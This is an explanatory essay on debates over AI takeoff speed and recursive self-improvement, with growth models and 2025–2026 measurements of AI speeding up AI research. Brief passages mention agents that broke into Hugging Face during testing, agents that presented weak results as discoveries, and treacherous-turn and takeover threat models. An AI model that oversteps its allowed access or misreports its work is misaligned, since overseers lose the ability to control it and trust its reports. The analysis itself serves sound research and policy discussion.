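Exponential growth need not be explosive. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy gives the example of a savings account that pays 1 percent interest. The balance grows exponentially, but it takes about 70 years to double.

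A bigger problem is that Bostrom gave no units for intelligence. A participant in the online reading group asked whether a computer that calculates twice as many square roots per second is twice as intelligent, or more intelligent by a fixed amount because it can predict the weather a few days further ahead. The same series of machines could show exponential growth on one scale and linear growth on the other. To learn anything useful from the equation, a developer has to ask what a system will be able to do, and when.

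### The first readers

Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes to days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one. Human-level AI would increase optimisation power, the effort put into improving the system, by attracting investment and contributing to the research itself. Recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, might be low because one missing insight could make many finished parts work together, because a human-level system could quickly read the whole internet, or because its owners could buy more computers.

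Katja Grace, who led the reading group, reconstructed this argument in ten steps in *Superintelligence 6* (2014) and said she did not think it held. Her main doubt concerned the crossover, the point after which a system's own work contributes more to its improvement than everyone else's work does. Bostrom's argument works only if the crossover comes soon after human-level AI or growth is explosive before the crossover.

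Grace used Google to show how far away a crossover could be. If Google makes searching 10 percent faster and its employees spend 0.5 percent of their time on searches, they save 0.05 percent of their time, and the next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast. Google would need about 1,400 such improvements in a row to work twice as fast. If each improvement instead made everything its employees did 10 percent faster, a little over seven would be enough. Today's AI companies are closer to the second case than Google was, because their researchers use their own models to write code and run experiments.

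She also checked whether more effort reliably speeds up technological progress. Spending on renewable energy research rose steeply after the 1979 oil crisis, yet the measures of progress she found hardly responded. This was only one example, and she had not investigated it further, but it was more evidence than Bostrom's chapter offered.

A participant asked why an AI would not already have read the internet before reaching human level. Later events have supported this objection. Developers trained language models on much of the internet long before the models could do most human work, so a future system will not gain a sudden advantage by reading it. Another participant suggested that a human-level system could still acquire new resources by earning or stealing money, though this would matter more to a small project than to a government with a large budget.

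The AI developer Ben Goertzel accepted more of the argument. He expected human-level AI in one or two decades and thought superintelligence would follow in well under 16 years. But in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, Goertzel (2015) accused Bostrom of treating possible disasters as likely ones. For example, in describing a fast takeoff, Bostrom assumed that the resulting AI would be bad for people. Goertzel pointed out that developers would build and teach an AI rather than pick one at random from all possible minds. He suggested experiments on weaker systems to find out what conditions produce a treacherous turn. The results would be a better guide than intuition if stronger systems behaved similarly.

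Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, thought the book had shown that the risks deserved research but had not settled whether takeoff would be sudden. He quoted Hanson's objection that intelligence is a name for being good at many mental tasks, so "there's no one place to improve it". He also reported that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suspected problems might become exponentially more complex and stop AI near human level. Bengio has since become one of the best-known scientists warning about the dangers of advanced AI. Brundage added that the book contained little about how to get competing companies to collaborate.

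Benthall tried to show that self-improvement must reach a limit. He considered an ideal reasoner that makes predictions from data and listed four ways to improve it. It could calculate more accurately until its calculations were perfect, and faster until it reached the limit of its hardware. It could not improve its initial assumptions without evidence, and it could not collect evidence just by thinking. He concluded that public concern should shift to who controls data.

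Benthall's argument holds for a program that improves itself in isolation, but it does not establish how far above human ability the limits lie. AI companies also keep buying hardware and collecting data. They are still finding more efficient algorithms, so real systems must still be well short of the ideal reasoner. Benthall was right, though, that a developer would need much more than clever code.

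### Christiano and Yudkowsky

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano made perhaps the most influential case for gradual takeoff. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at improving AI, somebody will probably build one that is slightly worse at it, and before that, one slightly worse still. Each would be valuable, so companies would invest in it, and its effects would be widely felt before the next arrived.

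Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Output currently grows by about 3 percent a year and takes more than two decades to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year. His "slow" takeoff would therefore be the fastest economic change in history, and Bostrom might have classed it as moderate.

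People who expect a sudden jump often point to human evolution. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, but people have travelled to the Moon. Christiano answered that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so a small change could greatly increase that ability. He expected AI developers to leave fewer such gains undiscovered because they constantly select for usefulness.

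Yudkowsky debated Paul Christiano at length in 2021 about whether takeoff would be gradual or sudden. Yudkowsky thought regulation and slow-moving customers could limit early AI's effect on world output, so the economy might look normal until AI was already dangerous. He also doubted that investors would find every valuable intermediate step. In earlier writing he had compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron produces an average of 0.99 new ones, a burst of 100 leads to about 10,000 in total and then dies out. If each produces 1.01, the reaction keeps growing. Raising the average smoothly from 0.99 to 1.01 can therefore still produce a sudden result.

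Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to agree on a prediction that would separate their views, but they found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano gave less than an 8 percent chance that AI would be able to win a gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16 percent. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score. The result favours Yudkowsky by at least two to one, which is some evidence for his view but far from decisive. Neither system solved the hardest problem, which Christiano had given AI less than a 4 percent chance of solving.

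For developers, the practical difference is how much warning they can expect. If Christiano is right, they can learn from serious but survivable failures and revise their plans, though any developer that stops will probably have several close rivals able to continue. If Yudkowsky is right, a company that waits for AI to transform the economy before taking strict precautions may wait too long. Companies can hedge by basing their precautions on what models can do in the laboratory, which they can measure before customers adopt the models.

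### Many services instead of one agent

The engineer Eric Drexler questioned whether there would be a single system to take off. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described comprehensive AI services, a large collection of systems that each perform a limited task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Some of these services would develop new ones, so AI could automate AI research without any program that rewrites itself or pursues long-term aims of its own.

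This arrangement would help developers stay in control. They could limit the time, information and computing power available for each task, inspect what one service passes to another, and have independently built systems check the same work. A company could automate the search for better training methods, for example, while its staff decided which model to train. A mistake in one service would also be easier to isolate than one in an agent that ran the whole company.

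The main reply is that customers want agents. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that act on their own would be more useful than systems that only advise, and would learn better because they could choose what to try. A company that has to approve every step works more slowly than a rival that does not. Competition could therefore push developers to join the services together and remove the people between them.

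Drexler's argument is also less reassuring about speed than about control. Automated research could accelerate just as quickly in a network of services as in one machine. If it did, the staff assigned to review each result might become the slowest part of the process, and the company would be tempted to review fewer results.

### Doubts about the classic arguments

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, argued in a 2020 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the classic case for AI risk depended on assumptions its supporters had rarely examined. One assumption was that AI would jump from unimpressive to overwhelming. If progress were more gradual, he expected people to see smaller versions of the problem first and to have better tools for solving it.

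He also thought the classic arguments wrongly separated a system's abilities from its goals, as though engineers would build a powerful mind and then give it a goal. In machine learning, training shapes both together. A household robot that cleans well but keeps breaking vases would be hard to sell, so its makers would have to teach it something about their customers' wishes to make it useful. Like Goertzel, he thought that the range of possible goals is weak evidence of which goals engineers will actually produce.

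The reply is that the same behaviour can fit several aims, so the robot may only have learned to avoid being caught. Garfinkel's point still matters for strategy because it implies that developers should examine the particular training methods they use. He continued to support research on the risks.

Grace returned to the subject in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), where she divided the case into three claims: superhuman AI systems will pursue goals, those goals will be bad, and the systems will be powerful enough to defeat humanity. Her objections included these:

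- **Goals.** A system may behave usefully without consistently pursuing one aim. It may often seem to be trying to do something but never turn this into a ruthless plan.
- **Values.** AI can learn to draw faces without leaving out the nose, so it might learn human values well enough too. Small errors need not be catastrophic.
- **Power.** People became powerful largely by sharing knowledge and cooperating. A more intelligent individual does not automatically gain money, legal rights or other people's trust.
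- **Speed.** AI might improve itself, but the feedback could be weak, or AI might remain a small part of the total research effort for a long time.

She also argued that the case proves too much, since corporations are more capable than any individual and often pursue goals that conflict with the public interest, yet they have not destroyed humanity. The comparison is useful but limited, because a corporation consists of people who can refuse orders, and it cannot make a million copies of its best employee overnight.

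Defenders of the original case answered that an intelligence explosion would undermine several of her objections. A system that revised itself many times might remove its own inconsistencies, and an aim that was close enough to human values at first might produce terrible results once the system became much better at pursuing it. Speed therefore matters more than it appears to in her list. Buyers can favour trustworthy systems and institutions can adapt if AI develops gradually within an economy of many systems, but they have fewer opportunities to do so if one system improves itself quickly.

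### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad asked for better evidence that intelligence could keep growing at an accelerating rate until machines were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considered this an extraordinary claim because growth usually slows as ideas get harder to find and other bottlenecks appear.

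He also argued that intelligence might grow much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, researchers have found that exponential increases in computing power brought roughly linear gains. If AI research works the same way, even a huge supply of artificial researchers and chips might produce only steady improvement.

But steady improvement on one scale can be exponential on another. Chess players use Elo ratings, in which every 400 extra points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by about ten. If a program gained 400 points a year, its rating would grow linearly, but its odds would grow tenfold each year and it would soon beat everyone. So although Thorstad's evidence counts strongly against unlimited growth, it cannot show that growth will stop before AI becomes dangerous.

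Thorstad's argument gives developers a reason not to base their whole strategy on an imminent intelligence explosion. A company that cuts its safety tests because it believes the winner will soon leave everyone else behind may be taking that risk for an advantage that never comes. But a burst of progress that lasted two years and then stopped would be consistent with his argument, and could still be too fast for a company to test its models adequately.

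### Whether gradual progress gives time to correct errors

In *Why They Disagree* (2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to extract and compare arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, an optimist, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regarded human extinction as unacceptable and agreed about what current AI can do. They disagreed about how quickly more capable AI would arrive and whether people could recover from failures. LeCun expected AI to advance gradually and people to develop countermeasures, as they had for earlier technologies. Yampolskiy thought people would get no second chance if they failed to control superintelligence.

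Even continuous progress can be too fast for companies and institutions to handle, because recovering from mistakes takes time. Suppose a company needs six months to notice a fault in its models, find the cause and fix it. If capability doubles every year, its newest model will be about 1.4 times as capable by the time the fix is ready. If capability doubles every three months, the model will be four times as capable, and the fix may not work on it. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the same point about institutions, which would have to respond much faster than they were designed to.

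Slow progress also does not help if errors stay hidden, as in the treacherous turn, or if a company sees an error but carries on because the model is profitable. More time improves a strategy only if developers use it to look for faults and are willing to act on what they find.

Some pessimists no longer base their case on a sudden takeoff. The reviewer Clara Collier called such a takeoff a key part of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *Contra Collier on IABIED* replies that catastrophe would be the likeliest result even if AI improved fairly slowly, and that the book's main scenario deliberately uses AI systems that can't improve themselves much. If so, ruling out an intelligence explosion would remove one source of danger but leave the problem of unreliable aims.

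### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor shifted the argument from AI laboratories to how people adopt the technology. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compared AI to electricity and the internet. They expected it to transform society, but over decades, because people have to turn new methods into products, learn to use them and reorganise their work around them. They rejected fast takeoff and considered superintelligence, as people usually imagine it, incoherent.

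The critics' evidence came mostly from uses where errors can do serious harm. AlphaZero could learn chess in hours by playing itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers could not safely let them learn from millions of crashes. One tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Although 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, its use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

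In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research quickly leads to superintelligence, replied that the most aggressive users, rather than the most cautious, would set the pace of adoption. Hospitals had been slow to buy specialised software, but in one study 76 percent of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. AI companies, the group argued, could adopt their own models immediately. It also noted that teenagers learn to drive in a few dozen hours, so self-driving cars' need for decades of data may be a weakness of current AI rather than a permanent limit.

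Narayanan and Kapoor predicted a gradual increase in automated AI research rather than a single moment when self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agreed that there would be no such moment, but noted that a continuous curve can be extremely steep. Both sides could therefore expect smooth progress and still disagree by decades about when its consequences would arrive.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor said that self-improvement was not central to their disagreement, because a system cannot remove legal, physical and organisational obstacles by improving its own design. They thought that benefits and risks arise when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it, which leaves society many chances to intervene. They also thought that people could control AI without fully aligning it, and that doing so did not look especially hard.

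The distinction between development and deployment works well for a sepsis detector, which can't harm patients until a hospital installs it, but less well for agents that can use a computer network during a test. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so before any customer had adopted them. Developers need strong safeguards inside the laboratory even if the rest of the economy changes slowly.

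In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), authors from both camps agreed that alignment was unsolved, so developers could not rely on training alone for safety. They supported independent audits and wanted to prevent AI from controlling critical systems autonomously or improving itself without monitoring. A company could follow this advice without first deciding which camp was right about takeoff.

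By late 2026, proponents of the normal-technology view were paying much more attention to self-improvement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation whose first topic was measuring progress toward recursive self-improvement. They expected AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but expected AI's effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations changed. For instance, AI might find drugs much faster while clinical trials still took years. They wanted researchers to ask how trials could safely be made faster, instead of ignoring the obstacle or treating it as permanent.

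Kapoor and colleagues also saw a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had tested this by giving agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The papers' authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

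The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as discoveries. They gave up their most ambitious targets within ten hours and finished with more than half the model budget unspent. When automated reviewers criticised the research design, the agents mostly added caveats and continued. A second model with different software made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions.

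Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Anthropic has also released stronger models since. Still, the failures were in decisions that an automatic score does not measure: what to investigate, when to change direction and whether the work is good enough. The experiment does not show how much AI speeds up research when people make those decisions and agents do the rest. A company's speedup from that arrangement can be considerable even if the agents would fail as independent scientists.

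### How the predictions have held up

Neither side has a clean record. The table lists some predictions that events have already tested.

| Prediction | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008: a small project could leap ahead by having its AI rewrite itself | Several large companies lead, and they spend billions on computing |
| Hanson, 2014: software might need centuries to rival human abilities | Models beat people at many kinds of mental work |
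| Drexler, 2019: many task-limited services would replace the single general agent | Companies sell general models, often as agents, and combine them with specialised tools |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025: AI research was nowhere near recursive self-improvement | AI had helped Anthropic's models improve at about twice their earlier rate |

Hanson was closer to the truth than Yudkowsky about who would lead, since progress has depended on enormous investment and on ideas from many groups. But he expected intelligence to require large numbers of separately improved modules, whereas one trained network can now write essays, prove theorems and repair software. That generality is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind. The answer in the last row depends on how recursive self-improvement is defined. People still direct Anthropic's research, so a system that designs its successor alone is still some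 way off, but recursive self-improvement in the broader sense has begun.

Social effects have been harder to predict than capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind *AI 2027*, had forecast the technology remarkably well in a 2021 essay but had mostly been wrong about its effects on society, and he agreed. In *AI 2027*, large American defence contracts with AI companies come in late 2026, but the Defense Department signed such contracts in 2025. A developer that forecasts its next model very accurately may still misjudge how governments and customers will respond.

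The strongest sceptical claim came in November 2025, when El Louadi wrote in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that there had been "exactly zero instances" of an intelligence explosion in the sixty years since Good's paper. He noted that people had devised every major new design of the previous three years, that self-improvement experiments levelled off after one or two rounds, and that progress followed smooth scaling laws. Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion since then either.

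El Louadi's supporting evidence is weaker than his claim. One graph shows AI improving smoothly with no sign of acceleration, but he produced the line by applying a scaling law to the growth in computing power, so it would be smooth whatever AI contributed to research. Another graph shows yearly gains on a standard exam falling from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose. Scores can't exceed 100 percent, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit.

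El Louadi's description of AI research is also out of date. According to Kirgis and colleagues, agents have since beaten human results at speeding up the training of small language models, and OpenAI announced in July 2026 that one of its models had helped train another and saved its researchers several weeks. People chose the goal in both cases, and neither amounts to runaway growth, but AI now contributes to its own development in ways that his evidence from 2025 could not have shown.

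The absence of an intelligence explosion before 2025 was never strong evidence against one. Good's argument applies only once machines are better designers than people, so sceptics and believers alike would have expected none before then. The rate of progress while AI does a growing share of the research is more informative, because the two sides expect different rates.

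## AI systems that improve AI: models and measurements, 2017–2026

Estimating how fast AI would progress in an intelligence explosion requires a model of how AI's contribution to research feeds back into AI. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied growth theory to AI in 2017, and several groups have since adapted its equations to AI that does AI research. In the simplest version, whether progress keeps accelerating depends on which of two numbers is larger, and nobody has measured either number well.

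### The standard model

Ord starts from an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

For AI, *A* is software efficiency, or how much work the software does with a given amount of computing power. *L* is the amount of research labour, and *δ* is a constant that sets the scale.

The parameter λ describes how well the work of extra researchers adds up. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2^λ. If λ is 1, progress doubles, but if λ is 0.5, it grows to only about 1.4 times as much, because researchers duplicate some of one another's work and spend time coordinating. The parameter β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Each time the software's efficiency doubles, the percentage improvement that the same staff can make in a year falls by a factor of 2^β. If β is 1, a team that had been raising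 efficiency by 20 percent a year would manage only 10 percent a year after efficiency doubled.

If the number of researchers stays fixed, progress therefore slows down. But once AI can do research as well as people, the labour supply grows with the software. A company with computing power *C* has research labour of *L* = *C* × *A*, since software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many artificial researchers. Solomonoff's model of 1985 used the same idea, with cheaper hardware instead of better software. Replacing *L* in Jones's equation gives

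d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *C*^λ × *A*^(1 + λ − β)

Each doubling of efficiency now doubles the labour, which speeds up growth by a factor of 2^λ, but it also makes ideas harder to find, which slows growth by a factor of 2^β. If λ is larger than β, the exponent is above 1 and each doubling takes less time than the last, whereas if β is larger, each doubling takes more time.

For example, λ = 0.8 and β = 0.3 give an exponent of 1.5, and swapping them gives 0.5. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the first takes twelve and the company adds no chips.

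| Doubling of efficiency | Exponent 1.5 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 8.5 | 12 | 17 |
| Third | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 12 | 34 |
| All four | 31 | 48 | 87 |

With an exponent of 1.5, every doubling after the fourth would happen within about ten months, so efficiency would reach infinity at about month 41. With an exponent of 0.5, efficiency would rise about 26-fold in ten years, compared with 1,024-fold if every doubling took a year.

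The model applies only after AI has taken over most of the research. If AI does a tenth of the work and people do the rest, doubling AI's efficiency increases total labour by only 10 percent, so the feedback is weak. But the feedback could strengthen quickly. Forethought estimated that human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the total cognitive work that AI can do grows more than 500 times as fast.

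Like Solomonoff's model, this one describes researchers who grow in number but not in quality. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. He considers the model conservative because the artificial researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### Estimates of the two parameters

In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated the ratio of λ to β, which is the number of times efficiency eventually doubles when research effort doubles. They used data from areas such as image recognition, where researchers know how much the computing power needed for a task has fallen and roughly how much research went into reducing it. Their central estimate was about 1.2, just above the threshold of 1, but they considered anything from 0.4 to 3.6 plausible. They therefore thought a runaway was more likely than not, though a ratio below 1 would rule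 one out.

A ratio slightly above 1 can still mean a long wait. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, each doubling takes about 93 percent as long as the one before. Starting from a first doubling of twelve months, efficiency would reach infinity after almost fifteen years. The wait also depends heavily on the length of the first doubling, which full automation could shorten by adding a great deal of research labour at once. If the first doubling took one month, efficiency would reach infinity in about fifteen months with the same parameters.

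Davidson and Tom Houlden later estimated the size of such a burst, allowing for both this jump and an eventual limit on efficiency. They gave it about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten. These probabilities depend heavily on judgement. The historical data are also hard to interpret, because AI companies hired researchers and bought chips at the same time. If much of the progress came from the extra chips, multiplying the researchers alone would achieve less than the estimates imply.

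### Whether a shortage of chips would halt the loop

Experiments need chips, so if a company suddenly had a hundred times as many researchers but no new hardware, most of them could be stuck waiting for chips. Economists describe this problem with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is below 1, a shortage of one input eventually limits output, however much of the other is added.

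The table shows how much faster research would go if labour grew while computing power for experiments stayed fixed. It assumes the two inputs mattered equally at the start and leaves out duplicated work and the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
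| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |

A small difference in elasticity could determine whether automation makes research four times as fast or thirty-two times as fast. But the rows are fairly close together at ten times the labour, so a company could measure its early gains from AI quite accurately and still not know which row applied to it.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power in AI research, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. When they counted all research computing power equally, they found that the two were good substitutes. When they measured computing power by how many experiments it could support at the scale of the leading models, they found that the two were complements, meaning that companies would need both. Which result is right depends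 partly on whether small experiments can replace large ones.

Davidson has argued that more research labour can often make up for limited computing power. AI systems doing research could choose experiments more carefully, stop unpromising ones early and look for methods that work at small scale. More efficient training would also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips could run more of them. Sceptics reply that some improvements work in small models but fail in large ones. If the leading models keep getting larger as software improves, a company may never be able to run many more full-scale tests than it can now. Both arguments are probably right about some kinds of research, but nobody knows how much of the progress comes from each kind.

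A survey at OpenAI suggests that its researchers feel the shortage of computing power. OpenAI asked what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30 percent of its computing power. They apparently valued a given share of computing power somewhat more than the same share of staff. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, when OpenAI had both better agents and more computing power. OpenAI expected a shortage of computing power to matter more as other obstacles disappeared.

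Even under a strict limit, with an elasticity of 0.67, research could go up to four times as fast as before. Further gains would depend on buying chips or using less compute per experiment.

### Improvement comes in rounds

In the standard model, every tiny gain in efficiency immediately helps produce the next. But laboratories have to design, train and test a new AI model before it can contribute. Ord corrects for this by counting each round separately and tracking how long it takes (its generation time).

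Suppose that a system starts with ability *A* = 1 and adds *A*² to its ability in one round each year. Its ability is 2 after the first year, then 6, 42 and 1,806 after the next three. If the system instead improves continuously, with d*A*/d*t* = *A*², its ability reaches infinity at the end of the first year, when the system with yearly rounds has only doubled. With yearly rounds, ability eventually grows faster than any exponential, but it never becomes infinite, because each round adds a finite amount and only a finite number of rounds have taken place by any date.

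Bigger gains cannot remove this limit. It disappears only if generation times shrink toward zero fast enough, as in the toy model of chip design, and then adding the same amount in every round is sufficient. This result corrects the economists' models, because in the continuous equation a company could make up for slow rounds with bigger improvements.

AI research contains many feedback loops of different lengths. A model can rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds. A better method of pretraining takes months to develop and use, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips might take decades. The shortest loops also produce the smallest improvements. An agent that keeps redesigning its scaffold while its weights stay the same will probably soon run out of useful changes.

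Ord therefore expects an intelligence explosion, if there is one, to accelerate as AI replaces people in the loop and rounds get shorter, then settle into fast exponential growth once rounds can't get any shorter, and finally level off when little remains to improve. For example, if each round makes a system 20 percent better and takes six months, the system improves 1.44-fold a year. If AI shortens rounds to a minimum of one month, the system improves about ninefold a year.

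Even without infinite or faster-than-exponential growth, AI progress could still be hard to manage. Ord himself notes that AI could make research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve. Developers would then face a decade of progress every year, with no more time than before to find and fix faults.

### How long a task AI can complete

To see whether anything like this has begun, researchers need to know how much of the work AI can already do. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the human time increases. A model that completes almost every ten-minute task, half of the two-hour tasks and hardly any that take a day has a time horizon of two hours, even if the model itself finishes in minutes.

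Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. These models also usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

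The faster growth may not come from AI improving itself. Epoch AI found that several measures of capability began to accelerate around the release of reasoning models in 2024, when AI was doing much less of the research. Developers use reinforcement learning to train these models to work through a problem before answering. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, had already put the growth at tenfold a year when METR updated its estimates early in 2026, and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing. Growth had not slowed by November 2026, which could be due to self-improvement or to further gains from reinforcement learning.

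Individual estimates have been very uncertain. Most tasks in METR's original calculation took people eight hours or less, so few were long enough to test the strongest models (METR, 2026). *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gave an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR has since added longer tasks, but they are expensive to create because it has to find people who will spend days on each one.

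Success rates on real work are much lower. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 35 percent of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13 percent in March. They completed 46 percent of tasks of two to four hours, which implies that they succeeded half the time only on tasks of a few hours or less. Naam calculated that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Part of the difference may come from researchers giving harder tasks to better agents, as OpenAI warned they might. But benchmark tasks also have clear instructions and a definite end, which much of a researcher's work lacks.

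Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tested six models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, although two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor did. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, keep their first attempt and miss the most important findings. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, though the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

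Time horizons help show when the equation *L* = *C* × *A* might start to apply, since the equation requires AI that can replace human researchers, but they don't measure λ or β. Ord also points out that a time horizon could become infinite without superintelligence. An infinite horizon would only mean that a system completed every task of the kinds in the test, however long, and the system might still be unable to learn from experience or have an original idea.

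### How much faster researchers work with AI

Speed-ups from AI are hard to measure, partly because people are bad at judging their own. In 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19 percent longer when allowed to use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, and METR had trouble repeating the experiment because some programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. If programmers hold back the tasks for which AI helps most, the experiment underestimates its benefits.

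METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study that avoids this problem by giving everyone AI. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave each of them eight hours of active work to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to do as well as those with Opus 4.6 did in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. This is good evidence about the difference between two models on one well-defined task, but it does not show how either compares with working without AI, or how much faster the whole process of developing a model would go.

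METR also compared people and AI by cost. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR chose a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Starting in May 2024, they cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two in 82 steps. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours, worth about $2,500, for each further 1 percent improvement, and that they spent most of that time on ideas that failed.

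Six AI models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 each for computing. Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5 percent and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. METR calculated an "expenditure horizon" for each model, the budget above which people would achieve more improvement than the AI. These ranged from $0 to $3,300. Later models may do much better, but the method is useful because it counts labour, experiments and the cost of running the AI together, while a count of finished tasks covers only one of the three.

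AI companies more often report how much code their models write. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its software. Claude's success rate on the company's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks had risen 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent. Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up training code. Models made the code run about 3 times as fast as the original in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

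Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were producing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but said this almost certainly overstated their productivity gain. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, examined what the increase might mean for research. If an engineer used to split the day evenly between writing code and deciding what to write, and every project needs both in fixed proportions, then even an AI that wrote code instantly could only double the number of projects finished and the amount of code produced. An eightfold increase therefore means that the proportions have changed. Engineers may be writing code they would previously have skipped, or using code in place of other work, and much of the extra output may be worth less than the first eighth.

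Anthropic's staff had earlier estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, this would literally mean that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee do everything four times as fast without it, including thinking, writing and attending meetings. Redwood Research thought this very unlikely. The distinction between speeding up all work and speeding up coding matters because the *L* in the model stands for all research labour.

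### How fast whole laboratories are improving

In its investigation of Anthropic, METR tried to measure the overall result of this work instead of its parts. Over eleven weeks, it saw data about training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to The Indian Express, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate, that progress had roughly doubled, had a wider range of 1.3 to 3.

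METR was confident that the acceleration at Anthropic did not come from increasing training compute faster than before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. On the simplest reading, AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Most of this came from people using AI as an assistant, and AI made few contributions entirely on its own.

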